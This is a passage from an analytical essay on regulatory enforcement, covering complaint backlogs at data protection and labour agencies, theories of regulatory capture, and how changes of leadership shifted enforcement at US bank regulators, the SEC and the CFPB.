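FRA did not check these statements, and staff who want a bigger budget have reason to stress their workload. In two authorities, legal officers said they lacked the resources to open certain investigations, while their managers thought resources were sufficient. The European Commission was also less sympathetic than FRA, pointing out that nearly every authority gained staff between 2020 and 2024 and that authorities are free to divide their resources among their tasks. This is true of their budgets, but a court can enforce their duty to handle each complaint, whereas no court will order them to open an investigation that nobody has asked for.

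Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology firms because they have their main European offices there. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). These include requests for advice, and only 3,385 went on to complaint handling, 27% more than the year before. Staff concluded 2,569 complaints, 9% more than in 2024, so the backlog grew by roughly 800. Of the concluded complaints, 1,691 had arrived before 2025, which means that only about a quarter of the year's new complaints were concluded within the year. The commission's budget rose by about €1 million, to €29.12 million.

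The Irish authority's own investigations are harder to count, because the 87 statutory inquiries it had open at the end of 2025 include both "own volition" inquiries and those that began with a complaint. Under Irish law, even an "own volition" inquiry can be a response to something that went wrong. The authority announced three new inquiries in 2025. One, into TikTok, followed the company's admission that it had stored some European users' data on servers in China. Another, into a children's hospital service in Dublin, followed whistleblowers' disclosures and a report of a data breach. The authority mentions no such prompt for the third, into the use of public posts on X to train the Grok AI models.

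The authority's larger inquiries show that self-initiated work can slow down as well as fall in number. In October 2019 the authority opened an own-volition inquiry into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. Investigators finished their reports in March 2021, but it did not issue a draft decision until December 2025. The authority gives no reason for the delay, and complaints may not have caused it. But an inquiry with no complainant can sit for years without anyone asking about its progress.

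Figures from elsewhere are less complete but show a similar trend. In the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, complaints rose from 1,334 in 2022 to 1,628 in 2024 and 2,276 in 2025, according to the ULD's *Datenschutzbericht für das Jahr 2025* (2026). In neighbouring Lower Saxony, the LfD Niedersachsen has reported a rise of around 70% and says this strains its existing structures.

In the GDPR's first year, Austria's data protection authority (DSB) received more than 1,600 complaints and opened 143 investigations on its own initiative, or about 8% of the combined total, according to *GDPR at One*, a white paper from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2025 complaints rose noticeably while staff numbers fell, as the authority's head, Matthias Schmidl, reported in *Aufgaben der Datenschutzbehörde* (2026). In the DSB's *Newsletter Nr. 02* (2025), he had already announced cutbacks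 that would not directly affect complainants. Staff would travel only when strictly necessary, and would comment on draft laws only when these raised fundamental questions of data protection. Schmidl called it a "mathematical certainty" that the number of staff is directly related to the number of tasks to be done.

Much of the recent increase comes from people using AI to write their complaints. The Irish authority reports that AI has increased the number of complaints and made their paperwork longer and more complex, and that the tools often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. In June 2026 it was on course to receive more than 20,000 cases that year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026). Bavaria's authority for the private sector, BayLDA, reports that AI tools correctly describe a data protection complaint as an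 easy, free way to get an official to look at a dispute. When data protection is a side issue in the dispute, the complaint is more likely to lead to objections, grievances against officials, and lawsuits.

AI therefore raises both C and c. If each of the 7,800 complaints in the worked example took 17 hours instead of 15, the same staff could carry out only 435 inspections, down from 825.

### Who complains and who does not

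This displacement would matter less if complaints led inspectors to the worst offenders. David Weil, whose work shaped the Wage and Hour Division's strategy, tested this with Amanda Pyles in the mid-2000s. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compares complaints with compliance by industry under the two main US laws on working conditions, the Fair Labor Standards Act and the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Some industries produced far more complaints than others, but differences in compliance explained only a relatively small part of the variation. Weil and Pyles therefore questioned whether agencies that rely on complaints send investigators to the right places, and warned that this problem grows as budgets shrink. It grows because, under the formula, a smaller budget leaves fewer hours for proactive work, until every case comes from a complaint.

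Part of the mismatch comes from differences in state enforcement. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2019, the Wage and Hour Division's Southeast region handled 39% of the division's complaint cases under the Fair Labor Standards Act, while its Western region handled only 9%. Officials told GAO that several south-eastern states do not enforce wage laws of their own, so workers there can only go to the federal division. In states with stronger laws, a worker with the same grievance may go to a state agency instead, and the division never receives the complaint.

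Fear is another cause. For *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (2026), Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed US shop and restaurant workers, which let them count violations that nobody had reported. Of the workers surveyed, 38% had experienced a violation. Only 26.5% of those workers complained to anyone, mostly to their own managers, and 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. At these rates, out of 10,000 workers, about 3,800 would have had their rights violated and about 53 would have told an agency. The survey covers two industries and relies on workers' own accounts, but even if it overstated violations by half, an agency would still hear from very few of the people affected.

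Unions made workers about eight times as likely to complain to the government, and Weil and colleagues attribute workers' general reluctance to complain to fear of retaliation. A labour inspectorate that waits for complaints will therefore tend to visit workplaces where employees already have a union to speak for them.

Many of the complaints that data protection authorities receive are really about something else. In Ireland, 42% of complaints in 2025 concerned people's right to see the data that an organisation holds about them. The Data Protection Commission reviewed these complaints and found that most had grown out of another dispute, such as a falling-out with an employer, an argument over money or poor customer service. Meanwhile, the Commission learned from a television programme in September 2025, not from a complaint, that a company was allegedly selling precise location data from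 Irish people's phones. The company then agreed to stop processing Irish users' location data.

### What complaints are good for

Agencies still have good reason to spend time on complaints, because most of those they take up are justified, at least in wage enforcement. GAO reports that the Wage and Hour Division found minimum wage or overtime violations in 80% of the Fair Labor Standards Act cases it closed in fiscal year 2019, when 64% of cases began with a complaint. Even if every directed case had found a violation, at least two-thirds of the complaint cases must have found one too. The division had already screened out some weak complaints, so the rate for all complaints may be lower, but investigators working through the queue are mostly recovering money that employers owe to workers.

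A single complaint can also reveal a practice that affects many people. An employee of the Irish Prison Service accepted that a prison needs security cameras but objected when managers used the footage to monitor attendance in a disciplinary case. The Irish authority found that the service had failed to show that this was necessary or lawful, and issued a formal reprimand. The service's other employees work under the same cameras. An inspector touring the prison would have seen the cameras but might not have learned how managers used the recordings.

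Complaints also come from outside the agency, so they can force it to look at a firm it would rather leave alone. If the agency chose every case itself, a worker in an industry it had misjudged would have no recourse.

The EU's solution for competition law, which was to abolish notifications, does not transfer easily to complaints. The Commission could abolish notifications because they came from firms seeking legal protection and seldom pointed to a serious offence, whereas complaints come from people who believe that someone has harmed them. In the white paper that proposed ending notification, the Commission also planned for complaints to become more important.

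### Sorting complaints and learning from them

An agency that cannot refuse complaints can still spend less time on the weaker ones. Spain's data protection authority takes complaints only through an online form that requires a digital identity, and uses automated procedures to sort them by severity. Other authorities send standard replies or combine complaints about the same issue. If 200 people complain about the same data leak and an authority spends 15 hours on each complaint, the total is 3,000 hours. It could instead investigate the leak once, for perhaps 300 hours, and write to all 200 people with the result.

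Denmark's authority mapped its internal procedures to find wasted steps, and cut its processing time from 2–4 years in 2015 to less than a year in 2022. According to FRA, which collected these examples from the authorities without testing them, the Danish authority used the time it saved for advice and public awareness. That work is worthwhile but isn't investigation, so an agency that saves time on complaints still has to decide to spend it on proactive enforcement.

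Officials who sort complaints quickly will sometimes make mistakes, such as closing a good case because the letter was badly written. Under the GDPR, complainants who disagree can go to court, and defending these lawsuits also takes staff time. The law gives authorities some discretion, since it requires them to handle complaints only "to the extent appropriate". Ireland's authority formally rejected or dismissed just 53 cases in 2025. It does most of its sorting earlier, when staff decide whether a message is a complaint at all.

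Complaints can also help an agency choose its own targets, as long as it doesn't simply go where complaints are most common. The Wage and Hour Division can use complaints this way in its list of priority industries only because a household survey gives it an estimate of violations that doesn't depend on complaints. Without such an estimate, the agency can't tell whether an industry has few complaints because workers are afraid to complain or because employers obey the law.

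Ireland's authority has found a way to look for unreported breaches without a survey. Organisations must report serious data breaches to it, and these reports fell by 16% in 2025. Organisations may have become more careful, or they may have decided that more of their breaches were too minor to report. The fall gave the authority a reason to start proactive work, and it has begun examining whether organisations keep an internal record of every breach, including minor ones, as the law requires.

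Sorting complaints can restore a good deal of proactive work, but a further rise in complaints can use up the hours it frees. Suppose the agency in the worked example, with 135,000 hours and 7,800 complaints, closes a fifth of its complaints after one hour each and spends 15 hours on each of the rest. It can then carry out 996 inspections instead of 450. If complaints rise by another 30%, it will have time for only 282 inspections under the same sorting rules.

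## Capture, avoidance of conflict and the age of an agency

Rising complaints can crowd out proactive work even when everyone at an agency wants to do it. Other theories focus on officials' own motives. After years of dealing with the same firms, officials may come to serve those firms' interests. Or they may learn that pursuing a firm brings trouble and that leaving it alone seldom does. Political scientists and economists have developed both ideas, which lead to opposite advice about how long regulators should stay in office.

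### Bernstein's life cycle

The best-known theory of how agencies age comes from the political scientist Marver Bernstein. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), he studied US federal commissions that regulate an industry from outside the ordinary government departments. The oldest was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. He argued that such commissions pass through four stages.

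In the first stage, "gestation", a group with a grievance, such as farmers who think the railways overcharge them, campaigns for regulation against the industry's opposition. The campaign can take many years, and the law that passes is usually a vaguely worded compromise.

In its "youth", the commission is energetic but inexperienced. The firms it regulates have better lawyers and challenge its powers in court. Meanwhile the reformers believe they have won and turn to other causes, as do the legislators who backed them.

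Bernstein called maturity "the process of devitalization". A commission at this stage has few allies left, so it avoids fights that it might lose. Its staff rely on precedent and routine, worry about the commission's security, and gradually adopt the industry's view of what is reasonable.

The last stage is "old age: debility and decline". The commission now mainly protects existing arrangements, including the position of the firms it regulates. Its work falls behind, and legislators see little reason to give it more money. A scandal or an emergency may eventually produce a new reform movement and start the cycle again.

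The names of the stages make this sound like a biological process. The judge and legal scholar Posner (2014) objects in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* that they are misleading, because Bernstein was describing how regulated firms take over an agency. If agencies simply wore out, even those that regulate thousands of small, disorganised businesses would decline, whereas a takeover requires an industry organised enough to carry it out.

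In *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, Weingast (1978) describes the same mechanism in terms of votes. Legislators support strict regulation while enough voters care about the issue to reward them for it. Once the public loses interest, only the industry still offers rewards, so legislators let the agency's policy move towards what the industry wants. But Weingast saw no reason why this should happen only once. If voters start to care again, the same legislators have a motive to revive the agency, however old it is.

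### The evidence for ageing

Bernstein had few old agencies to study. The Interstate Commerce Commission was 68 when his book appeared, but the commissions that regulated broadcasting and the stock market were only 21. His account of the later stages therefore depended heavily on one agency, and railways are an unusually concentrated industry.

Six years later, in *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein criticised the state of the field. He wrote that scholars had "freely generalized" that regulated firms capture their regulators, and that the claim had gained credence partly through repetition, while in-depth studies were rare. The literature he criticised included his own book. He asked for research that compared regulatory programmes.

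Some of that research appeared in the 1970s and did not support Bernstein. In *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, Meier and Plumlee (1978) tracked the political support, industry relationships and rigidity of eight regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes. The agencies did not necessarily lose support as they aged, and they became neither more captured nor more rigid. The sample is small, but larger than the one Bernstein had for his later stages.

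Weingast tested the theory against budgets. He argued that protecting an unorganised group, such as consumers, costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so appropriations should show which group Congress wants the agency to help. He applied this to consumer products, workplace safety, competition and advertising, food and drugs, and nuclear power. His theory of recurring political cycles fitted better than Bernstein's one-way decline in every area except food and drugs, where none of the theories he considered fitted. Weingast rightly called the results tentative. His budget figures cover three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for OSHA, which is too short a period to show how an agency changes with age.

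More recent work has weakened the case that capture is a general condition. Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak from strong capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a 2014 collection of studies. Suppose a rule produces benefits worth 100 and costs 60. If industry influence reduces the benefits by 20, the public still gains 20, and the capture is weak. If influence reduces them by 50, the public loses 10 and would be better off without the rule, so the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies are weakly captured, and found little credible evidence of strong capture.

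Researchers can easily see capture where there was none, because a decision that benefits an industry may also be the right one. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, a decision that listeners and radio manufacturers supported along with existing stations. Later writers attributed it to the stations' wish to keep rivals out, but the historical record contains no evidence that the stations exerted improper influence.

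### How a hidden bargain can last

Bernstein described capture without explaining how a firm and an official could trust each other enough to cooperate secretly, given that no court will enforce a bribe. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) explains this trust with a model in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly.

The model has a firm, a regulator and a "political principal", such as a legislature, that gives the regulator his powers. The legislature wants to keep the firm's prices close to its costs but cannot observe those costs, so it relies on the regulator to learn them. Sometimes the regulator discovers that costs are low. If he reports this, the legislature cuts the firm's prices. If he keeps quiet, the firm keeps the extra profit and can share it with him.

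If a regulator and a firm deal with each other only once, the bargain fails because the firm can accept the regulator's silence and then refuse to pay. If they expect to meet again, a firm that refuses to pay saves one payment but loses the regulator's silence for good. Suppose that silence is worth $1 million a year to the firm, which pays the regulator after each favourable report. A patient firm that values a dollar next year at 90 cents today can credibly promise up to $900,000 a year, while a firm that values it at only 50 cents can credibly promise no more than $500,000.

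The danger may also grow during a single relationship. The economist Jean Tirole, cited by Leaver, argues that trust builds over time and allows the two sides to risk larger favours. Each side also gains the means to blackmail the other over past favours.

The legislature can prevent the bargain in two ways. It can reward the regulator for reporting low costs, but the reward must be at least as large as the bribe the firm can promise, and in Martimort's model the legislature cannot commit to future payments. It can also reduce the regulator's discretion by letting his reports affect prices less, which makes his silence worth less to the firm. If a report of low costs now reduces the firm's profit by only $300,000, the patient firm in the example will offer no more than $270,000 for silence, so a smaller reward is enough to keep the regulator honest.

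The drawback is that prices now respond less to what the regulator learns. De Chiara and Schwarz, two economists who build on Martimort's work, describe his aim as explaining why regulation becomes less efficient over time. The legislature in his model chooses terms that make collusion unprofitable, so an agency can become slow and rule-bound even if no one in it ever takes a bribe. This makes the theory hard to test, because finding no corruption at an old agency does not show that the fear of corruption had no effect there.

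### Why a job can work better than a bribe

Martimort's regulator stays in office and can punish a firm that cheats him. Many officials leave after a few years. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) shows how a firm can still capture a succession of such officials by hiring them, although their short tenure should make capture harder.

In one model of capture, a firm develops a new product each period, and an expert at the agency looks for evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose each product earns the firm 10, one product in ten is dangerous, and a dangerous one does damage worth 50. Without evidence about a product, its expected damage is 5, less than the 10 it earns, so the policymaker will approve it unless the expert produces evidence of danger. An expert who hides such evidence lets the firm earn 10 and causes 50 in damage to other people.

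A firm would like to reward a lenient expert at the agency, but he cannot be sure that it will. If the firm has given well-paid jobs to the lenient experts who came before him, he can expect one too. Past bribes would not reassure him, because they are secret. The firm could not publicise them without inviting an investigation that might overturn its approvals, but it can always explain a hire by pointing to the expert's knowledge of the industry. The two sides never need to discuss the job, so protecting whistleblowers or monitoring meetings does little to stop this kind of reward.

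The arrangement works only if the firm is patient and deals with the agency often. A legislature could prevent it by banning all officials from joining the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz usually prefer a conditional ban, which applies only to experts who reported no evidence of danger, so the industry still gains some of the agency's expertise. But this ban also shuts out honest experts who found nothing because the product was safe. And if the firm can influence how safe its products are, it may spend less on safety, since every dangerous product that an expert reports gives it someone it is allowed to hire.

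Officials who want private-sector jobs can impress future employers by being lenient or by showing skill, and the empirical studies that De Chiara and Schwarz review have mixed results. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. The effect was much smaller when outside events such as recessions made hiring less likely, and other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. But DeHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms had, if anything, been slightly tougher than their colleagues, except for those who moved to jobs in Washington.

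### Keeping the critics quiet

Officials may also go easy on firms without wanting anything from them. The economist George Hilton, the source of the phrase "minimal squawk", argued in 1972 that regulators pacify firms in the hope of working for them. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) assumes instead that regulators want to do a good job but also want their peers and future employers to think them competent. They may go easy on firms because they dislike having their mistakes exposed.

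In her model, a regulator must decide whether to open a review that would cut a firm's prices. The review is justified only if the firm's costs have fallen. The regulator has imperfect evidence about costs, which abler regulators interpret more accurately, while the firm knows whether its costs have fallen. The firm threatens to publicise any mistaken review, but it keeps quiet if the regulator wrongly does nothing, because it profits from that mistake.

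Suppose there are equal numbers of able and less able regulators, and that able ones read the sign correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60% of the time. If all of them act on what they see, an observer who learns that a review was justified will think there is a 60% chance that the regulator is able. After a mistaken review, the chance drops to 20%. If the regulator does nothing, the observer learns nothing and stays at 50%. A less able regulator who opens a review can therefore expect a rating of 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%), which is worse than the 50% he gets for doing nothing. An able one can expect 56%, so she goes ahead.

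Less able regulators who care enough about their reputation will sometimes do nothing even when the signs suggest that a review is justified. They will not do this every time, because then only able regulators would open reviews, and opening one would prove ability. The bias disappears if outsiders also learn about the reviews that regulators should have opened but did not, since doing nothing would no longer hide anything.

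Term length matters because a regulator gets satisfaction from a good decision while in office but benefits from a good reputation mainly after leaving. With an interest rate of 5%, Leaver's formula gives reputation a relative weight of about 3.6 under a four-year term, 2.5 under six years and 1.4 under ten. Longer terms should therefore produce more reviews when costs fall. If capture were the main problem, longer terms should produce fewer, because they give the firm and the regulator more time to build a secret bargain.

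### The test on electricity regulators

Leaver tested these predictions on the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. A commission lets a private utility collect enough revenue to cover its operating expenses and earn a fair return on its assets. It sets this amount in a formal review, and the amount stands until the next one. A utility with expenses of 80 and a return of 20, for example, may collect 100. If its expenses then rise to 90, it will ask for a review. If they fall to 70, it keeps the extra 10 and has no reason to ask, so the commission has to start the review itself. Reviews held while costs are falling are therefore a fair stand-in for a commission's proactive work.

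She used data on 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Each served homes in only one state, so she could match it to one commission. She estimated how the length of commissioners' terms affected a utility's chance of facing a review in a given year, and whether the effect depended on the previous change in the utility's operating expenses. Her estimates accounted for recent reviews, differences between states and utilities, and the possibility that term length was a response to events.

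Longer terms were never associated with fewer reviews. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where costs had fallen most, and there was no effect where they had risen most. In most versions of the analysis, the effect was significantly larger when costs were falling, although versions that relied only on changes within each utility did not show this clearly.

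In the five states that changed the length of regulators' terms, the average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8, and the share of utilities facing a new review fell from 63.6% in 1982 to 4.6% in 1990. In 24 states that kept terms of six years or more, the share fell from 57.1% to 24.5%. The raw drop was 26 percentage points larger in the states that changed, but the difference was only marginally significant because there were so few of them.

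Each additional year in the term was also associated with household electricity prices that were 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. For a household using 9,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the saving would be about $6 a year. Leaver estimates about $20 for the average household, but her calculation implies annual use of about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. The lower figure is more typical for electricity, and hers looks like a figure for all household energy, including gas and oil.

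The main weakness of the data is that commissions did not consistently record who had asked for each review. Longer terms might have encouraged utilities to make more requests. If so, prices should have been higher under longer terms, but they were lower.

A more serious rival explanation is that commissioners with short terms may leave before they learn how to run a review. Leaver's best evidence against this comes from 11 states that shortened commissioners' terms in the 1970s and 1980s. The share of utilities under review dropped by about 20 percentage points around the time of the change, rather than declining gradually. The sitting commissioners had not suddenly lost their experience, but they may have had less time left in office. Still, a legislature that shortens terms may be signalling in other ways that it wants a quieter commission, and those signals could also have reduced the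 number of reviews.

The results contradict the version of capture theory in which long service makes officials easier to buy. The commissioners may still have been open to bribes, since the utilities may have found threats cheaper. Leaver does not go as far as recommending jobs for life. She measured the length of terms, not the age of commissions, so her test concerns a mechanism that might make agencies decline with age, but it does not show whether they do.

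### The Holifield hearings

In Leaver's model, the threat of criticism is enough to change what officials do. In 1965, GAO faced actual criticism from the firms it audited and their allies.

In the early 1960s GAO published a series of reports accusing named defence contractors of overcharging the government, and demanded voluntary refunds. Havens describes the reports as "increasingly shrill". The contractors complained angrily to Congress, where the Military Operations Subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations held hearings on GAO's audits. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, represented a district in southern California that did not depend heavily on defence work. According to a former congressional staff member whom Havens cites, Holifield was ambivalent but under pressure from other Californian members. The contractors had urged those members on, and some people believed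 that the Defense Department had too.

Holifield attacked GAO for treating the industry unfairly. Some members of his subcommittee disagreed, most notably Jack Brooks, but Holifield's view prevailed in the committee's report of March 1966. Havens thinks the episode almost certainly hastened the retirement of the Comptroller General, Joseph Campbell, who left for health reasons. He also thinks it probably made GAO much less aggressive in auditing defence contracts. The new Defense Contract Audit Agency, which audited only such contracts, may also have contributed by giving GAO a reason to leave them alone.

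Havens mentions no bribes or job offers, and the contractors didn't need any. They could publicise audits they considered unfair, while an overpayment that GAO missed was unlikely to lead to a hearing. This is the imbalance in Leaver's model. Her remedy, longer terms, would not have helped much here. The Comptroller General already had a single fifteen-year term and could retire on full salary at the end, so he had little reason to worry about his next job. Campbell left after eleven years anyway, and GAO still depended on Congress for its money and standing.

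The hearings had no visible effect on GAO's proactive share, which fell only later, when committees began asking for far more audits. After 1965, GAO instead changed whom it examined and how hard it pressed them. In 1967 Congress asked it to review the government's anti-poverty programmes, and Havens recalls the work as proof that GAO could examine politically sensitive programmes "without great risk to the institution". An auditor that thinks about risk this way can start as many audits as before but choose safer subjects.

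### What each theory implies for the proactive share

None of these theories was written to explain the proactive share, so the predictions below are inferences from how each one works.

| Theory | Proactive share as the agency ages | What should raise it again |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's life cycle | High in youth, then a long decline | A crisis that creates a new reform movement |
| Weingast | Rises and falls with public concern, at any age | Voters who care about the issue again |
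| Martimort | Falls as the legislature replaces officials' choices with fixed rules | Shorter relationships between officials and firms |
| De Chiara and Schwarz | No clear trend, but softer findings | A ban on industry jobs for officials who reported nothing |
| Leaver | No trend, but a quick drop when terms shorten | Longer terms, and publicity for cases that officials missed |

Counting mandated work separately helps to tell some of these apart. Suppose an agency handles 1,000 cases a year, of which 400 are self-initiated, 400 come from complaints and 200 are mandated. If it follows Bernstein's path and cuts its self-initiated cases to 200, the total falls to 800 and the proactive share drops from 40% to 25%. If the legislature instead responds as in Martimort's model and turns 200 of the self-initiated cases into mandated ones, the proactive share drops to 20% but the total stays at 1,000.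 The proactive share is lower in the second scenario, but the agency visits more firms that nobody has complained about.

The theories also differ on when and where the decline should appear. If long acquaintance is the problem, rotating inspectors between firms should help even at an old agency. Rotation should do little against the job offers that De Chiara and Schwarz describe, because their experts are new each time and learn what to expect from their predecessors' careers. If officials are avoiding criticism, we would expect them to drop self-initiated cases against firms that can make a public fuss, but keep those against small businesses that cannot. They would also keep answering complaints, since complainants can make a fuss too. The share of self-initiated cases would then be lowest in the industries with the most powerful firms, however young the agency.

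Bernstein's theory can explain the late rise in the Wage and Hour Division's proactive share only as the start of a new cycle. Weingast's version can explain the rise more easily, but would need evidence that voters had begun to care more about wages around 2010. When GAO's mandated work grew, Congress was asking for more information and had shown no fear that GAO's auditors were colluding with contractors, so the growth fits Martimort's account of a legislature taking away discretion less well than it first appears to.

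The proactive share, the percentage of cases an agency chooses itself, cannot reveal capture through job offers. Two agencies might each choose 40% of their cases themselves and visit similar firms, while inspectors at one report violations on 30% of those visits and inspectors at the other on 5%. Only a second inspection of the same firms could show whether the 5% reflects better behaviour by the firms or inspectors who have stopped reporting what they see.

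## Changes of leadership

A new head can change an agency's enforcement priorities within weeks, whereas capture and fear of criticism build up over years of dealing with the same firms. Researchers have good evidence of these sudden changes, but much weaker evidence on whether enforcement weakens the longer a leader stays.

### Seven agencies under Carter and Reagan

In the classic study, *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Wood and Waterman followed the output of seven US agencies through the last years of President Carter and the first years of President Reagan. They tested whether an agency's output shifted after politicians tried to steer it, for example with a new appointee, a budget change, a hearing, a reorganisation or a new law.

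Analysts often describe the shift after a change of leadership with two numbers: the change in the first month (w) and the fraction of each month's change that recurs in the next (d). After n months the total change is w × (1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹), which approaches w ÷ (1 − d). Suppose an agency carries out 100 inspections a month, then 10 fewer in the first month under a new head. If d is 0, the agency stays at 90. If d is 0.5, it falls to 85 in the second month and 82.5 in the third, and settles near 80. An order to stop certain inspections should produce a low d, while gradually replacing staff as they leave should produce a high one.

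All seven agencies responded to political tools, and appointments had more effect than budgets, hearings, laws or reorganisations. But the effects were probably larger than usual in this period, because Reagan had promised deregulation and so his appointees differed from Carter's more than most new heads differ from their predecessors. His appointees also arrived at about the same time as budget cuts, and the method can separate two causes only if they begin at different times.

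Staff can also resist their leaders. The EPA's legal cases collapsed under Ann Gorsuch, but its clean-air enforcement between 1977 and 1985 fits less well with the idea that agencies follow their political leaders. An agency with ample resources and staff eager to use them can even move its enforcement in the opposite direction to what its political leaders want. *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, which covers more than 1,000 public organisations, notes that researchers have since made little progress on what helps or limits political control, a question that requires data on staff expertise, outside support, budgets and much else.

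### Bank regulators, head by head

Three federal agencies supervise US banks, so several leaders can be compared over the same years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that are its members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the other state-chartered banks. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* averages each agency's formal enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025 over the tenure of each official in charge.

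The Federal Reserve's average number of enforcement actions has fallen by more than 58% since Daniel Tarullo, a governor, led its supervision without holding the formal title. Mergers and bank failures explain only part of this decline. The Federal Reserve lost 16% of its banks over the period, so its actions per bank still fell by about half. The FDIC lost 31% of its banks and the OCC 36%. When Brookings adjusts for these losses and compares the years before and after the pandemic, enforcement looks roughly flat at the FDIC and has risen at the OCC.

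The president's party did not predict whether enforcement rose or fell. At all three agencies, the average was lower under President Biden's appointees than under their predecessors. Brookings compares the pattern to a ratchet rather than a pendulum because each new head kept enforcement at the lower level or reduced it further. The EPA's inspections also fell under presidents of both parties. Bank regulators are a better test of changes in leadership because, until Trump's second term, their heads served fixed terms that did not coincide with the president's.

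Averaging annual enforcement actions over an agency head's tenure hides changes within it. If one head takes 100 actions in the first year, 80 in the second and 60 in the third, and the successor takes 60 every year, the average falls from 80 to 60. The successor appears to have cut enforcement by a quarter, although the whole decline happened under the predecessor. One unusual year can also distort the average for a short tenure. The OCC's actions jumped in 2024 and dropped back in 2025, and Brookings found no clear cause.

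Formal actions are also the last step in a mostly confidential process, so they don't show how often examiners visited or who chose which banks to examine. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had been too deliberative and had kept gathering evidence. An agency this slow to act can examine banks as often as before and still take fewer actions. The Federal Reserve has since adopted principles that appear to raise the threshold for action. The FDIC announced similar plans on 2 December 2026, including less intensive consumer-protection examinations (Hill 2026, *FDIC To Ease Consumer Compliance Exams In 'Reorientation'*).

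### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, usually gets a new chair when the presidency changes party. Jay Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer, replaced Mary Jo White as chair in May 2017. In the fiscal year that ended that September, the SEC brought 62 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries, a third fewer than the year before, according to a study by New York University and Cornerstone Research reported in the NZ Herald.

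Critics called the drop a retreat, but one year's figures are not enough to separate the effects of a gap between chairs, a staff shortage and a new policy, which all came within a few months of one another. A hiring slowdown was about to leave as many as 100 posts in the enforcement division empty. Clayton also wanted to concentrate on frauds against small investors, which would reduce cases against large companies even if the total stayed the same.

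The latest decline is longer and steeper. On 10 November 2026 the SEC (2026) reported 348 actions for the fiscal year that ended in September. The "standalone" actions in the table are mostly new cases. The non-standalone actions either bar people from the industry after a conviction or court order, or target companies that are late with their filings.

| Fiscal year | Chair | All actions | Standalone actions |
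|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gensler | 760 | 462 |
| 2023 | Gensler | 784 | 501 |
| 2024 | Gensler | 583 | 431 |
| 2025 | Gensler until January, Atkins from April | 456 | 303 |
| 2026 | Atkins | 348 | 235 |

The total number of actions fell by 436 between 2023 and 2026, and 201 of that decline came in 2024, before the leadership changed. Standalone actions, which are new cases, fell by 266 over the same period, with only 70 of that decline in 2024. The new leadership therefore looks more responsible for the decline in new cases than for the decline in the total.

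The categories can also mislead. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) finds that actions to bar people from the industry rose 64%, from 69 to 113, but the 113 include 66 cases against late filers, which earlier years' figures list separately. Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* counts those cases separately and finds a fall to 47. The standalone count may also make the agency's record look better than it is, since about 45 of the 235 actions came from sweeps of firms that had allegedly filed one type of form falsely, according to Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

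SEC leaders describe the decline as a shift from technical cases back to fraud. In the statement reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency criticises its previous leaders for bringing 95 record-keeping actions since fiscal year 2022. That is about 30 a year, so dropping them all would explain only around an eighth of the fall between 2024 and 2026. The change in targets is clearer. Less than 7% of standalone actions in 2026 were against public companies and their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013. That is at most 16 cases, compared with 62 in the year that alarmed Clayton's critics, although the two counts may use different definitions.

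### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau since 2025

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Its examiners normally pick the companies they think pose the highest risk to consumers, usually after months of analysis, so much of its work is proactive. President Trump dismissed its director, Rohit Chopra, at the start of 2025 and made Russell Vought acting director. Stop-work orders in February paused 274 examinations and 189 monitoring exercises, according to findings summarised in National Law Review's *Inspector General Releases Report on Impact of CFPB Cutbacks*.

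On 16 April the bureau's chief legal officer replaced all its earlier priorities with a memo to staff, *2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities* (Paoletta, 2025). He ordered a 50% cut in supervisory "events" and told supervisors to focus on correcting harms that consumers had complained about. He also wanted to return to the mix of 2012, when 70% of supervision concerned banks. The share for other lenders had since risen to more than 60%. Supervision of student loans, medical debt and digital payments became a low priority. Examiners were to leave work to states that had ample authority to do it, unless a statute required federal involvement.

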